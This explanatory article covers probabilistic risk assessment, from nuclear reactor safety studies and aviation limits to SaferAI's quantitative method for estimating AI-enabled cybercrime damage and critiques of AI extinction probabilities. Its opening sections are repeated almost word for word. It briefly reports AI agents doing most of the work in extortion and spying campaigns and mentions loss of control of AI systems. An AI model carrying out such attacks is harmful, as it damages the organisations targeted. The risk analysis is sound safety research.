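# Probabilistic risk assessment for frontier AI

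## How nuclear and aviation engineers estimate risk, and what AI companies do

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often a system will cause harm, and how much, by mapping the paths that lead to harm and giving each step a probability. Nuclear and aviation engineers have relied on it for decades. SaferAI, a nonprofit founded by Siméon Campos, proposes using it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Critics respond that nobody knows enough about AI to justify such numbers.

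### How the method works

Nuclear risk analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) traces these three questions to a 1981 article by John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan. An imaginary reactor with very few parts can show how analysts get from these questions to a numerical estimate of risk.

An event tree is a diagram that starts from a triggering event and branches forward through what may follow. In one example, a pipe in a reactor breaks once in a hundred years on average, and the core begins to lose its cooling water. The reactor has two emergency cooling systems, either of which can save the core alone, and each fails 1 time in 100. The event tree for this example has three end points.

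| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The first system works | 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| The first fails, the second works | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.000099 |
| Both fail and the core melts | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The bottom row is the accident rate: one in a million a year, provided that the two systems fail independently of each other.

A plant may run for its whole life without its emergency cooling system failing when operators need it, so engineers can't get the 1 in 100 by counting failures there. Instead, they draw a second diagram, a fault tree, which starts from a failure ("no water reaches the core") and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Meltdowns are rare, but pumps and valves are common enough that engineers have records of how often they fail. Suppose the pump fails to start 6 times in 1,000, the valve sticks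 3 times in 1,000, and a maintenance crew leaves the line shut 1 time in 1,000. Any one of these would stop the water, so the chance of failure is very nearly their sum, 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100. Where two things must go wrong together, engineers multiply the probabilities instead.

Multiplying the probabilities can badly underestimate the risk if failures share a cause. Suppose the same crew services both cooling systems, or both use the same power supply, and this shared cause disables both systems 1 time in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It adds 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million, to the original estimate of one in a million. The accident rate is now about 11 times the original estimate, even though every number in the first calculation was correct.

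The estimate is also uncertain in two ways. Whether the pump starts on the day the pipe breaks is a matter of chance, which analysts call aleatory uncertainty. Analysts also don't know whether the pump's true failure rate is 6 in 1,000 or 20 in 1,000, and this lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. A few thousand test starts would reduce the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatory uncertainty. According to Johnson's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, PRA analysts typically report a mean and several percentiles rather than a single figure. But the percentiles only reflect the uncertainties included in the model, so an analyst who never thought of the shared crew will report a range around the wrong estimate.

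### The Reactor Safety Study

American reactor safety was originally based on "credible" accidents rather than probabilities. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had designers postulate a list of these accidents and show that the plant could cope with each one. The list included loss of outside power. Bartel explains that a meteor strike was considered possible but not credible, so nobody had to design for it. The AEC's approach also relied on conservative engineering and several independent layers of protection.

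Earlier attempts to estimate probabilities had gone poorly. In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford site, which made plutonium for weapons, proposed examining each link in the "chain of events" leading to disaster. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not produce realistic figures, partly because its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure. When Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the damage from a worst-case accident in 1957, some of the experts it consulted refused to give a probability because they thought any number would encourage the belief that such a number could exist.

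Worse, the numbers that people did produce were sometimes absurd. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts a dispute in the late 1960s over the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when something routine went wrong. General Electric put it at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called such figures "fake probabilities", and experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. E. P. Epler, the consultant who had raised the problem, estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in a thousand demands. He had allowed for common causes of failure, such as the defect that had disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

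In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study reactor safety. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered. Rasmussen and Saul Levine of the AEC worked on it for three years with some 60 people, at a cost of about four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over regulation from the AEC, published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. It is usually known by its document number, WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team combined event trees with fault trees, as in the toy reactor above, and followed thousands of accident paths through two real designs. They used component records to estimate how often a safety system would fail "even where no data on total system failure exist".

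The study's final estimate was that each reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per year, fifty times the one-in-a-million chance officials had expected it to confirm. For the 100 reactors then expected by 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country each year. But the consequences looked milder than people had feared, because the most likely sort of meltdown would kill nobody. According to Wellock, the main contributors to the risk were seemingly minor events such as small coolant leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than the huge pipe break designers had worried about most.

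Few readers got that far, because of the executive summary. It compared the risk from reactors with the risks from fires, plane crashes and hurricanes, and said 100 reactors were about as likely to cause an accident with 1,000 deaths as a meteor was to kill 1,000 people in an American city. Plane crashes can be counted, but the reactor figures came from a model, and the summary put the uncertainty in its probabilities at only a factor of five either way. Wellock traces the comparisons to an AEC commissioner, James Ramey, who saw their public-relations value.

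Criticism grew until the NRC set up a review panel in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It was sure that the error bounds were far too narrow, and blamed thin data, doubtful statistics and the team's inability to quantify common-cause failures. It also found that the study had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires or human error. Seven months before the study came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short NRC history for students, quotes the panel as calling some of the calculations "indefensible". The panel still thought that event trees and fault trees, given adequate data, were the best tool available.

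In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not consider the study's overall risk figure reliable, in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). Newspapers reported this as a rejection, but the Commission also supported wider use of PRA in regulation. Its instructions to staff were, I think, sensible for most engineers' purposes: they could use the techniques to rank accident sequences and compare designs, but not to state absolute failure probabilities without an adequate data base.

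## How nuclear and aviation engineers estimate risk, and what AI companies do

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a system will cause harm, and how much, by mapping the paths that lead to the harm and giving each step a probability. Nuclear and aviation engineers have relied on it for decades. SaferAI, a nonprofit founded by Siméon Campos, proposes to use it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Critics respond that nobody knows enough about AI to justify such numbers.

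### How the method works

Nuclear risk analysts ask three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, traces these questions to a 1981 article by John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan. An imaginary reactor with very few parts can show how analysts use them to produce a numerical estimate of risk.

An event tree is a diagram that starts from a triggering event and branches forward through what may follow. In a simple example, a pipe in a reactor breaks once in a hundred years on average, and the core begins to lose its cooling water. The reactor has two emergency cooling systems, either of which can save the core alone, and each fails 1 time in 100. The event tree for this example has three end points.

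| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The first system works | 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| The first fails, the second works | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.000099 |
| Both fail and the core melts | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The bottom row is the accident rate: one in a million a year, provided that the two systems fail independently of each other.

A plant may run for its whole life without its emergency cooling system failing when the operators need it, so engineers estimate the 1 in 100 using a second diagram, called a fault tree. It starts from a failure ("no water reaches the core") and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Suppose the pump fails to start 6 times in 1,000, the valve sticks 3 times in 1,000, and a maintenance crew leaves the line shut 1 time in 1,000. Any one of these would stop the water, so the chance of failure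 is very nearly their sum, 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100. If two things must both go wrong to cause the failure, the engineer multiplies their probabilities instead. This method works from the track record of pumps and valves, which are common enough to have one, because meltdowns are too rare.

Multiplying failure rates can badly underestimate the risk when a single cause can disable both systems, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose one crew services both cooling systems, or both draw on the same power supply, and this shared cause disables both 1 time in 1,000. That adds 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million, to the original one in a million. The accident rate is then about 11 times the original estimate, even though the failure rate used for each system was correct.

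The estimate also has two kinds of uncertainty. Whether the pump starts on the day the pipe breaks is a matter of chance, which analysts call aleatory uncertainty. They also may not know whether the pump's true failure rate is 6 in 1,000 or 20 in 1,000, which is epistemic uncertainty. A few thousand test starts would reduce the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatory uncertainty. Johnson writes in *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* that PRA analysts typically report a mean and several percentiles. Those percentiles cover only the uncertainties included in the model, so an analyst who overlooks the shared crew will publish a range around the wrong estimate.

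### The Reactor Safety Study

American reactor safety originally rested on a list of "credible" accidents rather than on calculated probabilities. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had designers draw up the list and show that the plant could cope with each accident. The list included loss of outside power but not a meteor strike, which, as Bartel explains, was considered possible but not credible. The AEC also relied on conservative engineering and several independent layers of protection.

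Early attempts to estimate the probability of a nuclear disaster had gone poorly. In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford site, which made plutonium for weapons, proposed examining each link in the "chain of events" that leads to disaster. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not produce realistic figures, partly because its staff had trouble imagining every way a failure could happen. When Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the damage from a worst-case accident in 1957, some experts refused to give a probability, arguing that any number would encourage the belief that such a number could exist.

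Some of the estimates were absurd. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts a dispute over the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when something routine went wrong. General Electric put it at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, complained of "fake probabilities". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the chance somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. E. P. Epler, the consultant who had raised the problem in 1969, estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in a thousand demands. He had allowed for common causes, such as the defect that had disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

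In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered. Rasmussen and Saul Levine of the AEC spent three years and about four million dollars on the study, with some 60 people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over regulation from the AEC, published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400 after its document number. Rasmussen's team joined event trees to fault trees, as in the toy reactor above, and followed thousands of accident paths through two real designs. They used component records to estimate how often a safety system would fail "even where no data on total system failure exist".

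Officials had expected the study to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. The final estimate was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, fifty times higher. For the 100 reactors then expected by 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country each year. The estimated consequences were milder than people had feared, with no deaths from the most likely kind of meltdown. According to Wellock, the main contributors to the risk turned out to be seemingly minor events such as small coolant leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than the huge pipe break that designers had worried about most.

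Public argument centred on the executive summary instead, which compared the risks of reactors with those of fires, plane crashes and hurricanes. It estimated that 100 reactors were as likely to cause an accident with 1,000 deaths as a meteor was to kill that many people in an American population centre. Plane crashes can be counted, but the reactor figures came from a model, and the summary put the uncertainty in its probabilities at only a factor of five either way. Wellock traces the comparisons to an AEC commissioner, James Ramey, who saw their public-relations value.

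Criticism grew until the NRC set up a review panel in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed the error bounds were far too narrow. It blamed sparse data, doubtful statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures. It also found that the study had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires or human error. Seven months before the study came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant had damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short NRC history for students, quotes the panel calling some of the calculations "indefensible". The panel still thought that event trees and fault trees, given adequate data, were the best tool available.

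The NRC's response in January 1979 was only partly a rejection of the study, although newspapers reported it as one. In the policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable. But it also supported wider use of PRA in regulation. Staff could use the techniques to rank accident sequences and compare designs, but not to state absolute failure probabilities without adequate data.

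Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Pumps in the secondary cooling system failed, and the backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorized maintenance procedure. A relief valve then opened, as it should, but stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Coolant drained away, and the operators, misreading their instruments, switched off pumps that the core needed. WASH-1400 had warned about this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error. The team had not foreseen the exact sequence, and Bartel points out that they had analysed a different make of reactor. The accident therefore supported their ranking of causes, but it was much weaker evidence for the figure of 1 in 20,000, since a single meltdown is consistent with a wide range of rates. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1995 the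 NRC's policy was to use PRA wherever methods and data allowed, alongside the older rules.

### The two thresholds that AI authors cite

The nuclear industry has a limit on core damage of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The limit has a weaker status than Behrens and Özcan give it in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, where they describe it as something US operators must demonstrate. Under the NRC's formal objectives, which concern health, a plant should make up less than a thousandth of the total risk to the people living near it. An advisory committee proposed the core damage figure in 1987 to help apply the NRC's safety goals, according to an NRC paper (1997), and a later NRC paper (1998) still ranks it below the health objectives. Johnson, who does probabilistic risk assessments for a living, calls it a goal and not a binding rule, and puts the typical estimate for US reactors at around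 1 in 100,000. The estimate of 1 in 20,000 that startled officials in the 1970s would also have met the limit.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets the permitted probability of a failure according to its severity. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and one that seriously injures or kills a few passengers no more than about once in 10 million. For a catastrophic failure, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft, the limit is about once in a billion flight hours.

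*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) presents one per billion flight hours as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. But the FAA applies that figure to each separate failure condition, and an aircraft has many. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure comes from a target of one accident per 10 million flight hours from all systems together, divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions. The target for the whole aircraft is therefore a hundred times looser than the paper's figure.

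The FAA does not allow designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, and it generally does not accept a calculation alone as enough proof, because the analysis itself is too uncertain. For some equipment, it does not ask for a probability. For example, it requires evacuation equipment to have particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead, because so many things can lead to an emergency evacuation that nobody can work out the odds. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found the same mixture of firm rules and probabilities in all five industries they compared.

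### What AI companies do

AI companies mostly write their limits in words. Their policies rest on capability thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes as capabilities beyond which a system poses too much risk. In practice, companies promise extra safeguards if a model reaches one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies often rate a new model's risk in words too, such as "low", and a reader cannot tell whether that means one chance in a hundred a year or one in a million.

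Koessler and colleagues give an example of a limit on the harm itself, a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is more like a rule about the pressure in a reactor's pipes, with no estimate of how often the core will melt. Touzet and colleagues point out that capability scores are inputs to a risk estimate, which also depends on who attacks, what they attack and how the harm unfolds.

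Nuclear power and aviation also have regulators that set the limit on risk. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance, the level of expected harm that a society, regulator or company decides not to exceed. Each developer sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders can rarely work out what it is.

Some of the gap comes from the technology. A fault tree for a cooling system ends in pumps and valves that people have tested many times. Touzet and colleagues describe uncertainty about AI as largely epistemic, because there is little accident history, outside researchers have limited access, and developers train models on data instead of assembling them from parts they understand.

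Lawmakers have begun to ask for risk assessments without settling how to do them. The European Union's Code of Practice, which accompanies its AI Act, calls on signatories with the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks and, under Measure 3.3, to model them with "state of the art" methods, a phrase it does not define. California's SB 53 also calls for frontier developers to assess such risks and leaves the method largely open. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reported that the field has no consensus on what the state of the art is.

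## The case for numbers and SaferAI's method

SaferAI has been trying to supply the risk assessment method that lawmakers left unspecified. The OECD's *Siméon Campos* profile lists Campos as SaferAI's founder and a board member. BlueDot Impact's *Inside SaferAI*, an event announcement, names Henry Papadatos as executive director. SaferAI also advises AI companies, publishes ratings of their risk management and helps write European standards for complying with the AI Act, so its ideas about measurement could end up in regulation.

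### Why SaferAI wants numbers

SaferAI starts from the fact that capability thresholds limit a source of danger rather than the harm itself. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a summary SaferAI posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that a company can't tell whether its safeguards are sufficient unless it estimates the harm they are meant to prevent.

Thresholds stated in words also leave room for interpretation. One of OpenAI's depends on whether a model can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create known biological or chemical threats. Two people could read the same test results and disagree about whether the assistance was "meaningful", perhaps while a finished model is waiting for release. SaferAI complains that companies will find such thresholds "easy to internally revise when they become inconvenient".

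Anyone who gives a number has to write down the assumptions behind it. If a company estimates that attackers get past a defence 40% of the time, a security specialist who believes the figure is 10% can dispute it, and anyone can calculate that the total would fall to a quarter of the company's estimate. SaferAI takes WASH-1400 as its model for this because critics could challenge particular data and methods in that study.

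*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that numerical predictions are also useful because they can be proved wrong. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures don't move, they have to re-examine their work. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove. The paper acknowledges that testing is less clear-cut in practice, because AI models and patterns of attack keep changing together, which makes it hard to link a trend to any one level of AI ability.

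Finally, a regulator can compare a number with a limit, or with the risks of another industry. Touzet and colleagues add that numbers let analysts see which step of an attack benefits most from AI, and which uncertain estimate is most worth researching further. But they don't claim that numerical estimates are more accurate than verbal ones, and they warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially precise-looking ones.

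These arguments support publishing a calculation more than they support trusting its answer. A company under commercial pressure can change a number as easily as a word, and halving the probability of one step halves the whole estimate. Outsiders could at least see the change if the company had published its working.

### From a risk tolerance to a safeguard

The framework that Campos and colleagues published in February 2025 starts with a risk tolerance. They prefer to express it as a probability and a severity per year, such as a 1% chance a year of a given amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a probability attached to a described event. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that an AI model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure, which is much looser than the nuclear and aviation limits. They want regulators to set the tolerance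 through a democratic process. Until then, they ask developers to state their own and consult the public about it.

A developer can't directly measure an AI model's yearly chance of causing damage, so it translates the risk tolerance into two kinds of indicators that it can measure. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for the level of risk, usually a score on a test of dangerous abilities. A key control indicator (KCI) measures how well a safeguard works, for example how often users get around the model's refusals. Campos and colleagues connect the two with if-then rules. In an example they label as fictional, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must protect it against theft to a specified security level, which keeps the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

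Fixing any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determines the third. If a regulator has set the tolerance and a developer knows its AI model's score, the developer can work out how strong the safeguards must be. Campos and colleagues expect developers to start more often from the tolerance and the available safeguards and work out how capable the model may be, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks. If a developer can't reach the required safeguard, it has to pause development until it can.

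Once an AI model is capable enough to cause serious harm itself, Campos and colleagues want positive evidence that it won't. They noted in early 2025 that nobody had yet shown how to produce strong evidence of that kind for a large language model, so the framework, read strictly, would stop a developer once its model became that capable.

The scheme also depends on linking test scores to a yearly chance of damage, which Campos and colleagues conceded was still difficult. SaferAI's December 2025 method is an attempt to establish those links.

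### Six steps from a scenario to a dollar figure

Murray and colleagues build a risk model for each scenario, meaning a mapped path from a source of danger to a harm, with estimates of how often attackers set out on it, how likely they are to reach the end and how much damage follows. For deliberate misuse, the formula has four factors:

**expected damage per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success**

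SaferAI's method separates actors from attempts because AI might draw new people into crime or let existing criminals try more often, and an expert may have quite different views on the two effects.

**Choosing scenarios.** Murray and colleagues use cybercrime taxonomies that give 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack type. They keep combinations that are plausible, have been common in the past or stand to gain most from AI, and Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) developed nine of them into full risk models. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this favours familiar crimes, but defend it on the grounds that they are looking only twelve months ahead.

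Familiar kinds of cybercrime may change within twelve months. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. Early in the year, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had reported a state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

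The analysts break an attack into factors by listing only the steps it requires and dividing each step until an expert could reasonably estimate it. They can divide too far. An expert asked about a whole stage will allow for routes that no diagram shows, but the estimate omits those routes when the analysts replace the stage with a few named parts.

The baseline is the risk when attackers do not use AI. Analysts estimate it from historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and a specialist reviews the figures.

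In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year at a crime that takes four steps. The steps have success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.25, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying these gives each attempt a 3% chance of success, so the 1,000 attempts produce an average of 30 successful crimes a year. If each crime does $200,000 of damage, the total averages $6 million a year.

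The analysts next choose an indicator, a measurement of AI ability, for each factor. Murray and colleagues regard experiments that compare people working with and without AI as more informative than benchmarks, but such experiments are expensive, and each applies to an AI model that will soon be out of date. They therefore settled for benchmarks, looking for ones that researchers respect, whose tasks they could rank by difficulty, and that the best AI models had not yet mastered. SaferAI chose Cybench and BountyBench from more than 20 candidates. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

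**Eliciting uplift.** Uplift is the increase in risk over the baseline. There are no records from which to calculate it for a newly released AI model, so SaferAI uses expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates from specialists. The experts suppose that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one an AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten, then estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a given step. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the analysts draw a curve through the estimates. The analysts can then use a new model's benchmark score to read an estimate off each curve without consulting the experts again.

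SaferAI runs the sessions under the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first makes an estimate alone. The group then discusses the results while experienced forecasters question the reasoning, and the experts can revise their estimates. The analysts combine the revised estimates. To curb overconfidence, the protocol requires each expert to give the lowest and highest plausible values as well as a best guess, and then state how confident they are that the true value lies within that range.

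*Quantitative AI risk assessment* puts a single scenario, assessed by nine experts, at $10,000 and eight weeks. To cover more scenarios, SaferAI also had a language model play five different cybersecurity specialists and averaged the resulting estimates.

In the invented example, suppose the experts conclude that AI brings in ten more groups, raises the attempts per group to 30 and increases the chance of success at three of the four steps.

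| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 20 | 30 |
| Step 1 succeeds | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Step 2 succeeds | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Step 3 succeeds | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Step 4 succeeds | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| All four steps succeed | 0.03 | 0.054 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $6 million | about $19.4 million |

The number of attempts rose by 80%, from 1,000 to 1,800, and the chance of success rose by the same proportion. Together, these increases more than tripled the damage.

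These figures can be used to set a KCI threshold in the February 2025 framework. Suppose a regulator will tolerate $4 million a year of extra damage from AI in this scenario. AI adds about $13.4 million, so the threshold would require the developer's safeguards to prevent about 70% of the increase. A developer whose best safeguards prevent only half of it would have to stop.

The table uses one figure for each factor, but the experts gave ranges, and some factors influence others. To account for both, SaferAI combines the estimates using a Bayesian network and Monte Carlo simulation.

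### Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each event to the events it affects. Each event has a set of probabilities that depend on the outcomes of the events pointing to it.

Suppose an attack has two steps, and half of all attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers succeed at each step 80% of the time, and the rest succeed 20% of the time. The average success rate at each step is therefore 50%, and an analyst who multiplied the averages would put the chance of completing both at 25%. The correct figure is 34%, because skilled attackers complete both steps 64% of the time and the others 4%. Skill affects both steps, so it plays the same role as the shared maintenance crew in the reactor example.

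A network with an arrow from "skill" to each step gives the right answer here, and analysts can also use it to reason backwards. If an attacker has completed the first step, the chance that he is skilled rises from 50% to 80%, and his chance at the second step rises from 0.5 to 0.68. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.68 gives 0.34 again. SaferAI therefore asks experts for the chance of each step given success at the earlier ones, because multiplying those chances gives the correct overall probability if the experts' estimates are accurate.

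When an attacker has several routes past the same obstacle, the network instead calculates the chance that at least one works. If two independent routes work 30% and 20% of the time, both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so at least one works 44% of the time.

SaferAI's networks are simpler than the technique allows. Murray and colleagues do not model the likelihood that more criminals will attempt a crime once it becomes easier, although they say one could expect this. For simplicity, they also set the leak term, the usual allowance for routes that the analysts haven't thought of, to zero. Both choices would tend to make the estimates too low.

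Monte Carlo simulation turns the experts' ranges for each factor into a range for the total damage. The analysts fit a curve to each expert's range, which makes values near the best guess more likely than extreme ones. A computer then draws a value for every factor and calculates the damage. In the invented example, one draw might be 45 actors, 40 attempts each, a 0.08 chance of success and $150,000 per crime, for a total of $21.6 million. Another might be 70 actors, 25 attempts each, a 0.03 chance and $300,000, for a total of $15.75 million. After ten thousand draws, the analysts sort the totals and report the range that contains, say, the middle 90% of them. SaferAI takes all the values in a draw from the same expert, because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may well be pessimistic about the others, and mixing the experts' answers would hide that pattern.

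The resulting range reflects only epistemic uncertainty about each factor's average value, because Murray and colleagues don't simulate random variation between years. A 90% range of $8 million to $40 million would therefore describe where the average yearly damage probably lies, and damage in an unlucky year could fall far outside it. They accept that their method probably underestimates total damage when a few enormous losses account for much of it, and they recommend modelling such losses separately.

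### Bands, thresholds and guarantees

Other researchers who favour numbers have doubts about using such exact ones. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three co-authors proposed in 2025 that analysts place each risk in a broad band. Touzet and colleagues describe the scheme as having six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and nine levels of likelihood, which together give a risk level from one to ten. The analyst finds the likelihood by multiplying the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm.

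The bands span orders of magnitude, which suits new or very rare events because an expert who couldn't choose between 2% and 5% may still be sure that the answer isn't 50%. But they can also hide real changes. If one band ran from $1 million to $10 million and the next from $10 million to $100 million, the invented crime would move up a band when its damage rose from $6 million to $19.4 million, but would stay in the same band if its damage rose from $20 million to $65 million.

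Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, also use Bayesian networks, but to determine when an AI model has crossed a threshold. They reviewed the cyber thresholds in AI companies' policies and found that most weren't based on specific threats. They suggest breaking a threat into measurable variables, estimating the risk using evidence from benchmarks, adversarial testing and the real world, and updating the estimate as more evidence arrives. They illustrate this with phishing but don't propose a definitive threshold, so someone would still have to decide how much phishing is acceptable.

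SaferAI's leaders accept that some risks are beyond this kind of calculation for now. Campos and Papadatos co-wrote *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a June 2025 University of Oxford memo that recommends numerical estimates where modelling is possible and carefully described scenarios where the error bars would be too wide. The memo treats cybercrime as a good candidate for numbers, because there is a long record of incidents and small attacks are likely to give warning of larger ones. It describes the severity of losing control of an AI system as hard to quantify, because the possible outcomes vary so much. In the comments under *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a SaferAI team member wrote that the team's work on loss of control was taking a "very different", more qualitative approach.

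For the worst outcomes, Touzet and colleagues want a firmer assurance than a low probability. One precedent is aviation's rule against designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which exists to keep submarine hulls watertight, goes further. It certifies a submarine on the basis of facts that inspectors can verify, such as test results and the origin of materials. It does not accept probabilistic estimates, because nobody can verify them.

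Touzet and colleagues want regulators to demand similar guarantees against the most severe AI risks, and probabilities for the rest. Developers would struggle to provide such guarantees now, because they don't build their models from parts they understand. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that developers could prove safe.

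## The case against probabilities of AI harm

SaferAI's models estimate yearly losses from particular crimes, but the AI probabilities most people have heard concern human extinction and are mostly personal judgements. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found the field, puts the risk at 10 to 20%. But Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the risk at 99.99%.

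Critics say that probabilities of AI harm are falsely precise, meaning that they are stated more exactly than the evidence allows. An estimate of 99.99% is the obvious example, but 10% is also falsely precise if the person who gives it can't explain why it isn't 1%.

### Can anyone know the chance of extinction?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. They made this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using the forecasts. But they think a government that restricts what people may do owes those people a justification, and they know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

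One way to justify a probability is to point to past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers count as similar. For AI extinction, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution. Neither comparison helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

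A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should happen. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a catastrophe. No comparable theory connects progress in AI, and governments' responses to it, with the chance of extinction.

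The remaining way to judge a probability is by the forecaster's track record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
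| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

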